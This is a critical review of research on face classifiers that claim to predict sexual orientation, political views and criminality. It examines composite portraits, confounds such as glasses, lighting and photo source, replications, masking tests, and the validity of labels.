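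The composite face of the men the classifier scored as gay has a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and a faint trace of glasses. The composite of the men it scored as straight has darker skin, more facial hair and a shadow across the forehead, which Kosinski and Wang attribute to baseball caps. The women it scored as straight appear to smile more and wear more eye make-up than those it scored as lesbian.

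Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician who also founded eugenics, developed composite portraiture while looking for criminal types in prison photographs. His *Composite Portraits* describes hanging portraits on a pair of pins so that the eyes lined up, then exposing one photographic plate to each in turn. If the plate needed eighty seconds of exposure and there were eight portraits, each was exposed for ten seconds. The composites of violent criminals were better looking than the men in them, because the irregularities of each face had averaged away. Gschrey, in *Gay Composite Portraits?*, sees the Stanford portraits as a return to Galton's project and notes that newspapers often used them to illustrate simplified accounts of the study.

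### What an average hides

Suppose that skin has a grey level of 200 and dark spectacle frames have a grey level of 50. In one group, 30% of people wear such frames, and in another, 15% do. Where the frames cross the face, the averages are

0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 200 = 155 and 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 200 = 177.5.

Both composites therefore show faint glasses, fainter in the second, although nobody in either group wears translucent grey ones. The first composite would look the same at that point if everyone in the group wore pale frames with a grey level of 155. Glasses are also weak evidence of which group an individual belongs to. A rule that guesses from glasses alone has an AUC of 0.575, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates.

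Average face outlines can also make a small difference between groups look large. If the average jaw width in two groups differs by a fifth of a standard deviation, an overlay of the two average outlines can show a clear gap. But if widths are normally distributed, a rule based on jaw width would have an AUC of only about 0.56.

Averaging faces also hides which features occur together. Suppose half of one group have both glasses and a beard and the rest have neither, while half of a second group have only glasses and the rest have only a beard. In both groups, 50% wear glasses and 50% have beards, so the two composites look alike in both respects. A classifier that checks whether a face has exactly one of the two features could still separate the groups perfectly.

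Making composites from only the highest- and lowest-scoring faces exaggerates the differences between the groups. Suppose three independent cues, one of them glasses, each occur in 30% of one group and 15% of the other, and a classifier simply counts them. Its AUC is only 0.66. Among 10,000 pictures, half from each group, about 150 show all three cues, so the 100 highest-scoring pictures all show glasses and the 100 lowest-scoring pictures show none. If the frames have a grey level of 50 and the skin behind them 200, the two composites differ by 150 at the frames, while the averages of the whole groups differ by 22.5.

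Calling Bullshit makes this criticism of the published composites and proposes a control, which is to split the photographs into two pools at random, train a classifier to separate the pools, and average the faces it is most certain about. It argues that if the original differences are meaningful, the control composites should be nearly indistinguishable. That expectation seems too strict, because even a meaningless score is highest for pictures that share the features it depends on, so the composites would probably look different as well. The control would still show how much of a visible difference comes from selection alone.

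A visible difference between composite faces doesn't prove that the classifier used it. A classifier that responds only to wrinkles around the eyes would score older people higher. Older people wear glasses more often, so glasses would appear in the composite of its highest-scoring faces, even though drawing glasses on a young face wouldn't change the score. A composite can also hide a feature that the classifier uses, such as an earring that hangs in a slightly different place in every picture and so blurs away in the average.

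Composites come close to showing the rule itself when a classifier works by comparing each picture with a template. Agüera y Arcas explains in *Who Are We Now?* that an average face can serve as the template. After the overall average face is subtracted, each pixel of a new picture is multiplied by the matching pixel of the template, and the sum of the products measures the resemblance. This is the best linear rule only if pixels vary independently and by similar amounts, and neighbouring pixels in a face don't vary independently. VGG-Face is also far from linear, so its composites are at best a source of guesses to check in other ways. Kosinski and Wang checked one of these guesses by looking through individual photographs for baseball caps.

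### Glasses, eyeshadow and the height of the camera

The best-known rival explanation came from Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They started from the glasses and eyeshadow in the composites, then asked 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Because the survey covered whole groups, it avoided the exaggeration that comes from choosing extreme faces.

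The answers matched the portraits in most respects. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people and more often said they liked how they looked in them. Among women under 40, those attracted to men were more likely to wear contact lenses, although both groups reported eyesight problems at about the same rate. This suggests the difference in glasses is largely a matter of taste.

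The two explanations conflict most directly over beards and skin tone. Wang and Kosinski suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect lower exposure to male hormones before birth. In the survey, men attracted to women were 35% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely. But men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men of that age. In later data from Agüera y Arcas's book, gay men were more likely than straight men to have stubble at around 30 and 55, and less likely at most other ages under 45. Fashion explains these changes with age more easily than hormones in the womb do, although there could also be a small biological difference.

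Wang and Kosinski mentioned testosterone's effect on pigment as a possible reason for the straight male composite's darker skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that straight men were slightly more likely than gay men to report a tan and 29% more likely to work outdoors. Gelman and colleagues suggest that gay men may edit their dating pictures more often. All three explanations involve changes to the same pixels, so the classifier's score can't be used to tell them apart.

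Camera angle matters most to the argument because it could mimic the differences in bone that Wang and Kosinski described. A photograph from below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead shorter. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians head-on. They pointed to the nostrils, which are more visible in the straight male composite than in the gay male one, and more visible in the lesbian composite than in the straight female one.

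Direct evidence exists for only part of this. Sedgewick, Flath and Elias (2017), in *Presenting Your Best Self(ie)*, had six assistants judge the camera height of 557 selfies on the dating app Tinder. Men had taken 38.2% of their selfies from below, compared with 16.6% for women. Women had taken 25.5% from above, compared with 16.9% for men. All the profiles belonged to people looking for the opposite sex, so the study doesn't cover gay men or lesbians. The habit also depends on the setting. Soranzo and Bruno (2020), in *Nonverbal communication in selfies posted on Instagram*, examined 2,000 Instagram selfies and found nearly the same share taken from below by men (20.8%) and women (18.4%).

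If gay men used low angles as rarely as the women on Tinder did, a rule that guessed "straight" for every low-angle photo would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.382 − 0.166)/2, or about 0.61. Finer differences in angle might raise that, but the classifier almost certainly needed other cues as well to reach 0.81.

### Seven questions against a network

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used their survey to predict orientation without photographs. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, their simplest rule was to guess that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and to flip a coin if both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time, so the rates of wearing eyeshadow differed by about 26 percentage points between the two groups. Adding six more questions, about make-up, long hair, short hair, coloured lipstick, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to about 70%,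 compared with the network's 71% for women.

Height, by contrast, is a physical trait that does differ between lesbian and straight women. About 10% of the lesbians in the survey were taller than five feet nine, compared with 5% of the straight women. But given one woman from each group, guessing that the taller one was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

The result shows that differences in presentation are large enough to produce a score like the network's for women. An AUC of 0.71 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network used facial bone structure. A photograph shows far more about presentation than seven answers do, so one might even have expected a higher AUC.

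Matching the network's AUC with survey answers doesn't establish that the network used only the cues in the survey, because rules with the same AUC can rely on different cues. The survey didn't include photographs, and the dating site didn't have answers to the survey's questions. Testing this would require asking the people in the dating site photographs those questions, then checking whether the network's score still separated lesbians from straight women who had given identical answers.

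The survey evidence has narrower gaps too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported the seven-question result only for women, whereas the network did better on men. A portrait doesn't directly show whether a woman works outdoors or likes how she looks in glasses. The survey also included only 253 women who identified as lesbian. Each test would have included 30% of them, or about 76, so the 70% estimate varied by about three points between random splits.

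### Kosinski and Wang's answers

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, and in their notes they list eye make-up, facial hair, necklines and caps among the differences. But they deny that this is the whole explanation. One reason they give is that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person across photographs, which should make it rely on fixed features rather than ones that change between pictures.

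That training probably helps, but it doesn't remove everything else. Glasses help identify someone who wears them in every picture, so the training doesn't teach the network to ignore them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite tests by Tom White. Using only VGG-Face's output, White could separate happy from neutral expressions with 92% accuracy and identify which of 576 faces were turned to the right without error. The output therefore encodes expression and pose, but these tests don't show whether the regression relied on them.

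Kosinski and Wang also argue that the dating photographs can't have been especially revealing, because human judges did no better with them than judges in earlier studies had done with standardised portraits. But their main claim is that faces contain cues that people fail to notice or interpret. If that is true, poor human performance is weak evidence that the photographs lack such cues.

The critics overstate how poorly people judge sexual orientation from faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that human judgement is no better than a coin flip once pose, lighting, glasses and make-up are controlled. They cite a study in which accuracy for men fell from 58% to 52% when friends, rather than the men themselves, had posted the pictures. But Tabak and Zayas, in *The Roles of Featural and Configural Face Processing in Snap Judgments* (2012), excluded glasses, jewellery and scars and showed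 each face for a twentieth of a second. Their 24 students still scored 0.64 for women and 0.57 for men, where 0.5 is chance. Expression and angle could still have contributed, because the pictures were not laboratory portraits.

Kosinski and Wang's best answer is their result from face outlines, which eyeshadow and skin tone can't directly explain, though camera angle, expression and beards still might. Testing these explanations requires removing the cues from the photographs or equalising them. Later work attempted this, including *A Replication Study* (2019), which used independent pictures.

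### The hormone theory

Kosinski and Wang say that, perhaps most importantly, their findings fit the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, male fetuses with unusually low exposure to androgens, and female fetuses with unusually high exposure, are more likely to become gay. Androgens also affect the face, so gay men should have somewhat more feminine faces and lesbians somewhat more masculine ones.

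An earlier version of the paper said the results gave "strong support" to the theory. The published abstract says only that the results are consistent with it. The author notes reverse the argument, treating the theory as support for the classifier. Either argument might work alone, but together they would be circular.

Calling Bullshit adds that this was a weak test of the theory. Supporters could have explained a lack of facial differences by saying that the hormones mainly affect behaviour, and any differences could also come from shared genes, diet, exercise or upbringing. It is also hard to use the theory to choose between bone structure and grooming as explanations. As Kosinski and Wang describe it, the theory predicts gender-atypical preferences as well as gender-atypical faces, so it fits a lesbian with less eye make-up as well as one with a larger jaw. None of this refutes the theory,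 but researchers can test it much better by studying people with known hormonal conditions.

Finally, Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming and lifestyle explain the entire result, because people make many of these choices unconsciously and might have to change how they live to hide them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues share the concern about privacy, though they see the main danger in mass surveillance, with or without AI. A classifier that relies wholly on proxies can still expose a gay person in a country that punishes homosexuality, and it can endanger a straight man there by labeling him gay because of his glasses.

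## What face classifiers still predict when cues are removed

Critics of the sexual orientation classifier listed cues it might have used, including glasses, beards, make-up, skin tone and camera height. Researchers have since tested such cues in two ways, first for sexual orientation and then for political views. They removed a cue from the photographs, or made it equally common in both groups, and measured how much of the AUC remained. They also removed everything except the cue and measured how well it predicted.

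### What a removal test can show

If a classifier trained on cow pictures with the grass cropped out still recognises cows, grass isn't necessary for predicting the label. If another is trained on the same pictures with the animals removed instead, and still does better than chance, grass is sufficient for some prediction. Both results can hold for the same collection, and neither shows what a classifier trained on the whole pictures used. That classifier could have relied mostly on grass, even if one trained without grass can learn to use the animal's shape, or it could have relied on the animal and ignored the grass.

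Both tests use a newly trained classifier, so they measure what information the altered pictures contain. Testing what a classifier relies on requires keeping the original one. Most removal tests on faces use new classifiers, so they can show that a given AUC is reachable without bone structure, or without glasses, but not which cues Wang and Kosinski's own classifier used.

### A replication on new photographs

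John Leuner repeated Wang and Kosinski's procedure for *A Replication Study*, his master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people that he collected from three dating websites. The AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 in the original study. The basic result held up, but this time the classifier did better on women than on men.

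A second classifier, which used only distances between facial landmarks, reached 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. This also repeats the original finding in general, but not the detail that mattered most to the argument about bone. The outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part in Wang and Kosinski's data, but it was among the weakest parts in Leuner's, where the eyes did best. The two samples differ in race and country, which may explain some of this. But smiling also moves landmarks, and in Leuner's data the composite of the gay men smiled more than the composite of the straight men.

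Leuner then shrank each face to a grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or a jaw. A classifier trained on these grids had an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, almost the same as with the landmarks. With a single square, it barely beat chance. So the rough distribution of colour and brightness predicted orientation about as well as the measured shape of the face.

All of these figures are harder to interpret because of how the pictures were gathered. The pictures of straight people all came from one general dating site. About 90% of the downloaded pictures of gay men, and 93% of those of gay women, came from two other sites that cater only to gay men or only to gay women. Anything that differs between the sites therefore predicts the label, including the users' countries, the usual style of photograph and the software that compresses uploads. Leuner mentions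 compression as a possible cue. Averaging a face into 25 squares removes fine compression marks, so they probably don't explain the result from the grids, but differences between the sites' users could explain it.

### Results that count against the critics

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had suggested that differences in camera height could look like differences in bone structure. Leuner used commercial software to estimate the angle of each head and found that upward or downward tilt had a correlation with sexual orientation of only 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. If the angles are roughly normally distributed, a rule based on this tilt alone would have an AUC of about 0.52 for men and 0.56 for women. The largest correlation for any angle was 0.16, for sideways tilt in men, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59.

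In the dissertation's abstract, Leuner calls this no correlation, which slightly overstates the result, since five of the six correlations were statistically significant. Leuner had also discarded faces tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees. But Wang and Kosinski had discarded faces turned well away from the camera too, so steep angles can't explain their result either. Small angles could still matter in combination, or shift the landmarks in ways that one correlation doesn't capture.

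Differences in facial hair were also unnecessary for predicting men's sexual orientation. In this collection, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, so a classifier that detected only facial hair would have an AUC of 0.565. When Leuner selected pictures so that exactly half of each group had facial hair and retrained the classifier, its AUC was 0.67, almost unchanged from 0.68.

The same test for glasses also gave 0.67, but it was a weak test because 20% of both gay and straight men wore glasses. Among women, 20% of the gay women and 4% of the straight women wore them, enough of a difference for an AUC of 0.58 from glasses alone. The test left women out because too few straight women wore glasses to balance the groups.

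One experiment altered the pictures but kept the same classifiers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had each taken two photographs of themselves, changing their glasses, facial hair or make-up and the camera angle to match a gay or a straight stereotype. Leuner ran all three classifiers (the deep network, the landmarks and the colour grid) on these portraits, and each classifier gave both pictures of a person the same label. This is evidence against the idea that changing the glasses and camera angle is enough to change a classifier's label.

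However, the test used only six portraits of three people. Leuner calculates that the agreement had a 1 in 512 chance of happening by luck, but this treats the three classifiers as independent, although they learned from the same photographs. A single classifier guessing at random would pass 1 time in 8, and one that labelled everyone straight would always pass. A label can also stay the same while the score behind it moves from 0.9 to 0.6. The most important problem is that the colour grid also passed, even though it can't represent the shape of a jaw, so passing doesn't show that a classifier relies on jaw shape. Leuner notes that the paired portraits had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothing colours.

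### A thin border and three numbers

The strongest evidence that other cues are sufficient comes from *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), a Northwestern University dissertation by Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of Wang and Kosinski. The work also appeared as a journal article, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). It used new pictures of 10,340 women and 5,124 men from a US dating site. All were white, and the gay and straight groups matched in age and number of pictures. Dawei Wang built the classifier with the same steps as Wang and Kosinski and fitted a new regression each time the input changed, but entered the twelve measures in the table directly into a regression.

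| Input | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cropped picture | 0.662 | 0.702 |
| Picture with the middle half covered | 0.602 | 0.620 |
| Twelve measures of expression, pose, eyes and glasses | 0.551 | 0.609 |
| Outermost 3.3% of the picture | 0.568 | 0.540 |
| Average red, green and blue of the picture | 0.563 | 0.529 |

The outermost 3.3% of a picture 224 pixels wide is a frame about two pixels thick. It is surprising that this frame, or three numbers that give only the picture's brightness in each colour, can predict anything. But the effects are small, though Dawei Wang calls several of them huge. An AUC of 0.620 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.43 standard deviations between two groups' average scores.

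Wang and Kosinski suggested that testosterone might explain the darker skin in their composite of straight men. Dawei Wang measured the brightness of the face and the background separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's by 0.017 in the face and 0.018 in the background. Hormones can't affect the background, so the simpler explanation is lighting, editing or location. In the red channel alone, the difference was larger in the face (0.027) than in the background (0.020), so there may also be a smaller difference in the skin itself.

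The crops include some hair and neckline, though, and a rectangle over the middle half may leave parts of both visible alongside the background. A second experiment in the same dissertation removed the person more carefully and tested traits that anyone can see. Dawei Wang cut the whole person out of photographs from two public collections, widened the hole to hide the outline, and filled it from the surroundings. Networks built to recognise objects and places could still predict the missing person's gender and age well above chance, and also race in the one collection that had labels for it. The networks may have used the size of the filled hole, but they probably also used the rooms and landscapes around it.

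### How both masking results can hold

Wang and Kosinski had covered their pictures patch by patch and found that the background made almost no difference to the score. This doesn't contradict Dawei Wang's result, because the two studies tested different things. Wang and Kosinski measured how one classifier's score changed, while Dawei Wang fitted a new regression at every level of masking, so it could learn to use whatever was left. A classifier given the whole face has little to gain from a border that reaches only 0.54 to 0.57 alone, especially if the face's brightness varies with the border's.

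The patch test can also miss a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Suppose overall brightness adds 0.4 to a man's score, in equal shares from 100 patches. Covering any one patch would then change the score by only about 0.004, and a map of sensitive areas would not reveal the effect. A cue in one place, such as a nose, would show up clearly. The earlier map is therefore good evidence that no particular object in the background mattered, but weaker evidence that lighting didn't. Neither study tested this directly by pasting new backgrounds around the same faces, changing the brightness of the whole picture, and running the original classifier again.

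### Politics in a million profile pictures

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, also ran a regression on the output of a face recognition network, this time to separate conservatives from liberals. The pictures came from 1,085,795 users of Facebook and a dating site in the US, Canada and the UK, and the labels were the users' own descriptions of their politics. In the largest group, US dating site users, the AUC was 0.72. Kosinski left out about half the dating site's users because they had called themselves centrists, chosen another label or said they didn't know, which made the task easier than classifying every user.

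Older people, men and white people in the US are more often conservative, and all three traits are visible in a face. Kosinski therefore recalculated the AUC using only pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity. It fell by 3.5 points on average, and was 0.68 for the US dating site users. Age, gender and ethnicity therefore explain only a small part of the result, at least when ethnicity is limited to the four broad categories the software could assign.

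Visible self-presentation also seemed to explain little of the network's accuracy. In the Facebook pictures, head angle alone gave an AUC of 0.58, expression 0.57, and facial hair and glasses 0.51 to 0.52. Together they reached 0.59, against 0.73 for the network. But these measures don't cover how a beard is trimmed, make-up, lighting or photo quality, and Kosinski accepts that broader and better measures might account for the whole result. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, also found links with self-presentation. Their networks were 61% accurate on 3,323 Danes, and the predictions correlated with how happy or neutral the expression was and, for women, with attractiveness.

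Todorov and Kosinski disagreed less about this study than the headlines suggested. In VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, Todorov objected that the photographs people post of themselves contain many clues unrelated to the face. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Kosinski told Simmons (2021) that the study concerned facial images, including head orientation and image quality, and did not examine biology.

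### Faces without make-up, jewellery or expression

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) did try to isolate the face in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*. They photographed people with an average age of 22 at a private US university and analysed 591 of them. The participants took off jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their skin until a fresh wipe came away clean. They pulled back their hair, covered their clothes with a black T-shirt, faced a camera at a fixed distance and relaxed their faces. Each also answered five questions about voting and political views, which gave a score from conservative to liberal.

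The researchers subtracted the part of this score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They then trained a regression to predict the rest from the network's description of each face, always testing it on a person it hadn't been trained on. The predictions correlated with the adjusted scores at *r* = 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30. Squaring the correlation gives 0.048, so the faces accounted for about 5% of the variation in political views.

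Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 result to a correlation of 0.38, or about 14% of the variation. The same conversion turns the laboratory result of 0.22 into an AUC of about 0.63. The drop from 0.38 to 0.22 doesn't show how much of the 2021 result came from self-presentation, because the data and the task also changed. The 2021 classifier was trained on over a million people and only separated declared conservatives from declared liberals. The laboratory classifier was trained on 590 examples at a time, most of them young and liberal, and predicted a position on a scale. A fair comparison would need laboratory photographs and profile pictures of the same people.

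The laboratory result is still the best evidence so far that something other than glasses, make-up and lighting links faces to politics, though it's less clear what. The researchers covered one small square of the pictures at a time, and the predictions changed most when it hid the eyebrows and eyes, the bridge of the nose, the corners of the mouth or the groove above the upper lip. Covering hair or background had almost no effect. But a slight tilt of the head also changes how several of the facial areas that mattered look in a flat photograph, so this test can't distinguish the effect of face shape from that of head angle.

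The one interpretable difference is open to the same objection. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces, relative to the distance between their pupils. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Raising the chin slightly affects this ratio in a similar way to holding the camera slightly low. The researchers asked participants to keep their chins level and averaged each picture with its mirror image, but mirroring only evens out turns to the left or right. They concede that head orientation may have played a role, though they think it was small. The procedure also couldn't undo plucked eyebrows or a suntan, although average cheek colour didn't predict political views.

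The abstract also says that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. This was the highest value in a series that varied erratically with the number of ratings per face. With one rating the correlation was 0.02, so a single guess carried almost no information, and with eight it was 0.10. It reached 0.21 with eleven ratings, which only 145 faces had, and fell to 0.02 with thirteen, which only 59 had. People may be able to detect a weak signal when researchers average their guesses.

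### A coarse control for ethnicity

The adjustment for ethnicity used a single variable, "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Participants were counted as "Caucasian" if three research assistants agreed on that label. The other 155 participants came from a variety of ethnic groups, but the adjustment treated them as one. Suppose these participants, 26% of the sample, consisted of two equally large groups, one half a standard deviation more liberal than average and the other half a standard deviation more conservative. Their differences from the average would cancel out, so the adjustment would subtract nothing. A classifier that could tell the groups apart, using no other information, would then reach a correlation of about 0.25, more than the 0.22 in the study.

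Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and address it by repeating the analysis on only the 436 participants whom all three assistants had labelled Caucasian. The correlation was again 0.22, so differences between the larger ethnic groups can't be the main explanation. Differences in ancestry within the white group could still contribute, as could family income or region, if they leave some trace in a face.

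### From students to politicians

The researchers then applied the classifier trained on white participants, without retraining it, to official portraits of 3,401 members of parliament and Congress. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variation and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. The correlation was 0.15 in the US and Canada and 0.08 in the UK. It was 0.12 among white politicians and at least 0.10 among men and women separately, so demographic differences between the parties' politicians don't fully explain the result.

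This transfer counts against attributing the laboratory result to a quirk of that studio or of those 591 people, which would be unlikely to predict the party of a British MP. Head tilt could still transfer if conservatives hold their chins a little higher in both settings. Politicians are also an unusual sample, as Kosinski and colleagues note when discussing earlier studies. Conservative voters may prefer candidates with a certain look, which would make the parties' politicians look different even if their voters looked the same.

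### Three routes between a face and a vote

Kosinski and colleagues propose three causal pathways between facial features and political orientation. In the first, the face shapes the mind. Other people see a man with a large jaw as dominant and treat him that way, so he gradually becomes more dominant, which may make him more conservative. In the second, a common cause affects both. Twin studies attribute more than half of the variation in facial features, and in political orientation, to genes, and hormones or childhood conditions could also affect both. In the third, the mind shapes the face. Liberals smile more intensely, which eventually leaves wrinkles, and differences in diet, drinking and smoking affect skin and fat.

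The study doesn't test any of these three pathways. Twin studies show that genes influence both faces and politics, but not that the same genes do. The researchers acknowledge that the third pathway had little time to operate in people aged about 22. That pathway also means that a feature can survive a face wipe and still be a product of how someone lives. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) accept that classifiers in this field find real patterns, but object that researchers attach a causal story to a pattern before ruling out the alternatives, including patterns that the researchers introduced when they collected the data. Three-dimensional scans, which Kosinski and colleagues suggest for future work, could largely rule out head tilt, but they wouldn't show which of the three pathways, if any, produced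 the correlation.

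## What the labels measured in criminality and personality classifiers

Removing cues from a photograph tests what a classifier can use, but not whether the label measures the trait it names. In the studies of sexual orientation and politics, the labels at least came from what people had said about themselves. Other researchers have trained classifiers on personality scores or on the label "criminal", which came from police files. If such a label measures something else, even a classifier that reproduces it perfectly hasn't learned the trait.

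### What "criminal" could mean

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply a distinction from the social sciences to machine learning. The construct is what researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. The operationalization is the observable stand-in for it, such as a new arrest. In a face classifier, the target concept is the construct and the label is the stand-in. Construct validity is how well a measurement measures what it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven parts, and the table applies each one to a score for being "criminal".

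| Part of construct validity | Question | Example for a "criminal" score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A score that flagged most kindergarten teachers would not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrests miss undetected crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | It should agree with anonymous surveys of offending |
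| Discriminant | Does it follow other things more than it should? | It should not depend on the type of camera |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not built into it? | It should predict later offences |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already think about the concept? | It should fall in later life, as offending does |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Police who watch high scorers will arrest more of them |

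High accuracy on held-out pictures shows only that a classifier reproduces the label. Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a US court risk score that defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, but they would all share the fault of treating arrests as reoffending.

The label "criminal" could mean that a court convicted someone, the police arrested them, or the police just have their photograph. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that US police take mugshots on arrest, so a label based on mugshots would include Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King. Convictions are better evidence, but about 95% of US convictions rest on plea deals, and 15% of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty.

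Bowyer and colleagues also imagine five photographs of one man: before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. They ask which photographs a developer should label "criminal". A developer who labels only some of them seems to assume that intending a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a face, while one who labels all five seems to believe in born criminals.

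This is a good argument against a program that detects criminals, but it doesn't rule out a correlation between faces and convictions. Men commit more crimes than women, and faces usually show a person's sex. A classifier could therefore predict convictions better than chance in the general population without any face changing, but the criminality studies claimed much more than that.

### Police photographs and company portraits

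Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) reprints their study with a reply to its critics. For the study, they collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The photos of the 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the web. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the authorities had published, and a city police department supplied photos of the other 400 in confidence. Wu and Zhang call the whole group convicted, although 45% were suspects. Andrews and colleagues, who criticize the study, are also imprecise about the label, describing these men as people who had been arrested.

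The best of four classifiers, a neural network, was 89.5% accurate and had an AUC of 0.95. A classifier that labeled every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate.

Wu and Zhang then tried to rule out other explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the classifiers had not just memorised the pictures. They conclude that the two sets of faces must really be separable. This is true, but any consistent visual difference between the sets, such as clothing, would make them separable. Adding visible noise to hide traces of particular cameras reduced the network's accuracy to 77%. Simpler classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks reached up to 84% without added noise. Camera traces and file compression are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

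Even after all these checks, the classifier could have been detecting facial expression. The "criminals" had more curved upper lips and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. A slight smile flattens the upper lip and widens the mouth, which increases that angle, so one would expect these differences if the non-criminals were smiling a little. Wu and Zhang answer that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the averaged non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look. Wu and Zhang had excluded obvious expressions but concede that they had not controlled for faint ones.

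According to Wu and Zhang's reply, the criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, whereas organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken most of the others for their websites. A man has more reason to look approachable on his employer's website than on an identity card. The source of the pictures could therefore produce much of the accuracy through expression alone, even if crime had no connection with faces. It might also explain their finding that non-criminal faces resemble one another more, which they call a law of normality, since company portraits tend to follow a standard style.

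The Scientific American opinion piece *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* points out that the criminals in the published examples wore T-shirts and the non-criminals wore suits. Wu and Zhang reply that the classifiers were given only cropped faces, which answers most of this objection. But they admit they could not control for socioeconomic status, and they expect that doing so would lower the accuracy. They also call it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal.

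That oversight matters because people also judge others by their faces. The Scientific American piece reports that people assign harsher sentences to those who look untrustworthy. If courts also convict them more readily, a classifier could predict convictions by learning which faces judges distrust. Wu and Zhang averaged the faces within several subtypes of each group, and 50 students' impressions of which averages looked criminal seemed to match the labels. Wu and Zhang present this match as agreement with intuition, but biased convictions would also produce it.

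Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of their method and give a calculation to show why. They assume that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.044, or 4.4%.

Even this estimate is generous, because the 7% comes mostly from company portraits. If the classifier had learned to recognise government ID portraits, it would flag nearly everyone who had one, and the chance would stay close to 0.36%.

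### Mugshots and research collections

In *Retraction Note*, Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew a paper that had reported 97% accuracy in detecting "criminal tendency". The paper compared 5,000 faces from mugshots published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 5,000 from five other face collections. Bowyer and colleagues found none of the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty" in the notes that come with the mugshots.

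All the pictures in both sets were grey, frontal and 128 pixels square, but the two sets had been produced differently. Every mugshot was a photograph of a printed photograph, taken with the same model of camera. The mugshots had been grey from the start and were stored as PNG files, which lose no detail. The other pictures were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras and stored as JPEG files, which discard some detail. Hashemi and Hall had converted these from colour to grey.

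This is perfect confounding, as if every photo of a cow showed grass and no other photo did. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged in their paper that such differences might have "slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues think it "infinitely more likely" that the network used only these differences. The data can't prove that, but they also give no reason to think it used anything more.

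To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,721 of the NIST mugshots and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. The classifier used only the directions of edges in small patches of each picture, and it was 95.9% accurate on held-out pictures. This test has the same confounding as the original study, so it mainly shows that a crude method can reach high accuracy. In a more informative second test, they ran the classifier on 689 pictures from a third collection, FERET. It labelled 63% of them criminal, although they expected almost nobody in the collection to have a conviction.

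They also describe a case in which the source of the images was clearly enough to predict the label. In one dataset for research on recognising relatives, both faces in each related pair were cropped from the same photograph. A program that compared only the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, beat several published methods.

The retraction doesn't mention any of this. Hashemi and Hall withdrew the paper because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper of this kind if the images for each label come entirely from a different source. For researchers who still want to test the idea, they suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They cite one study of human judges that took both groups from the same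 source. The judges' accuracy was low but above chance, and the researchers concluded that things other than the face probably drove many of the judgements.

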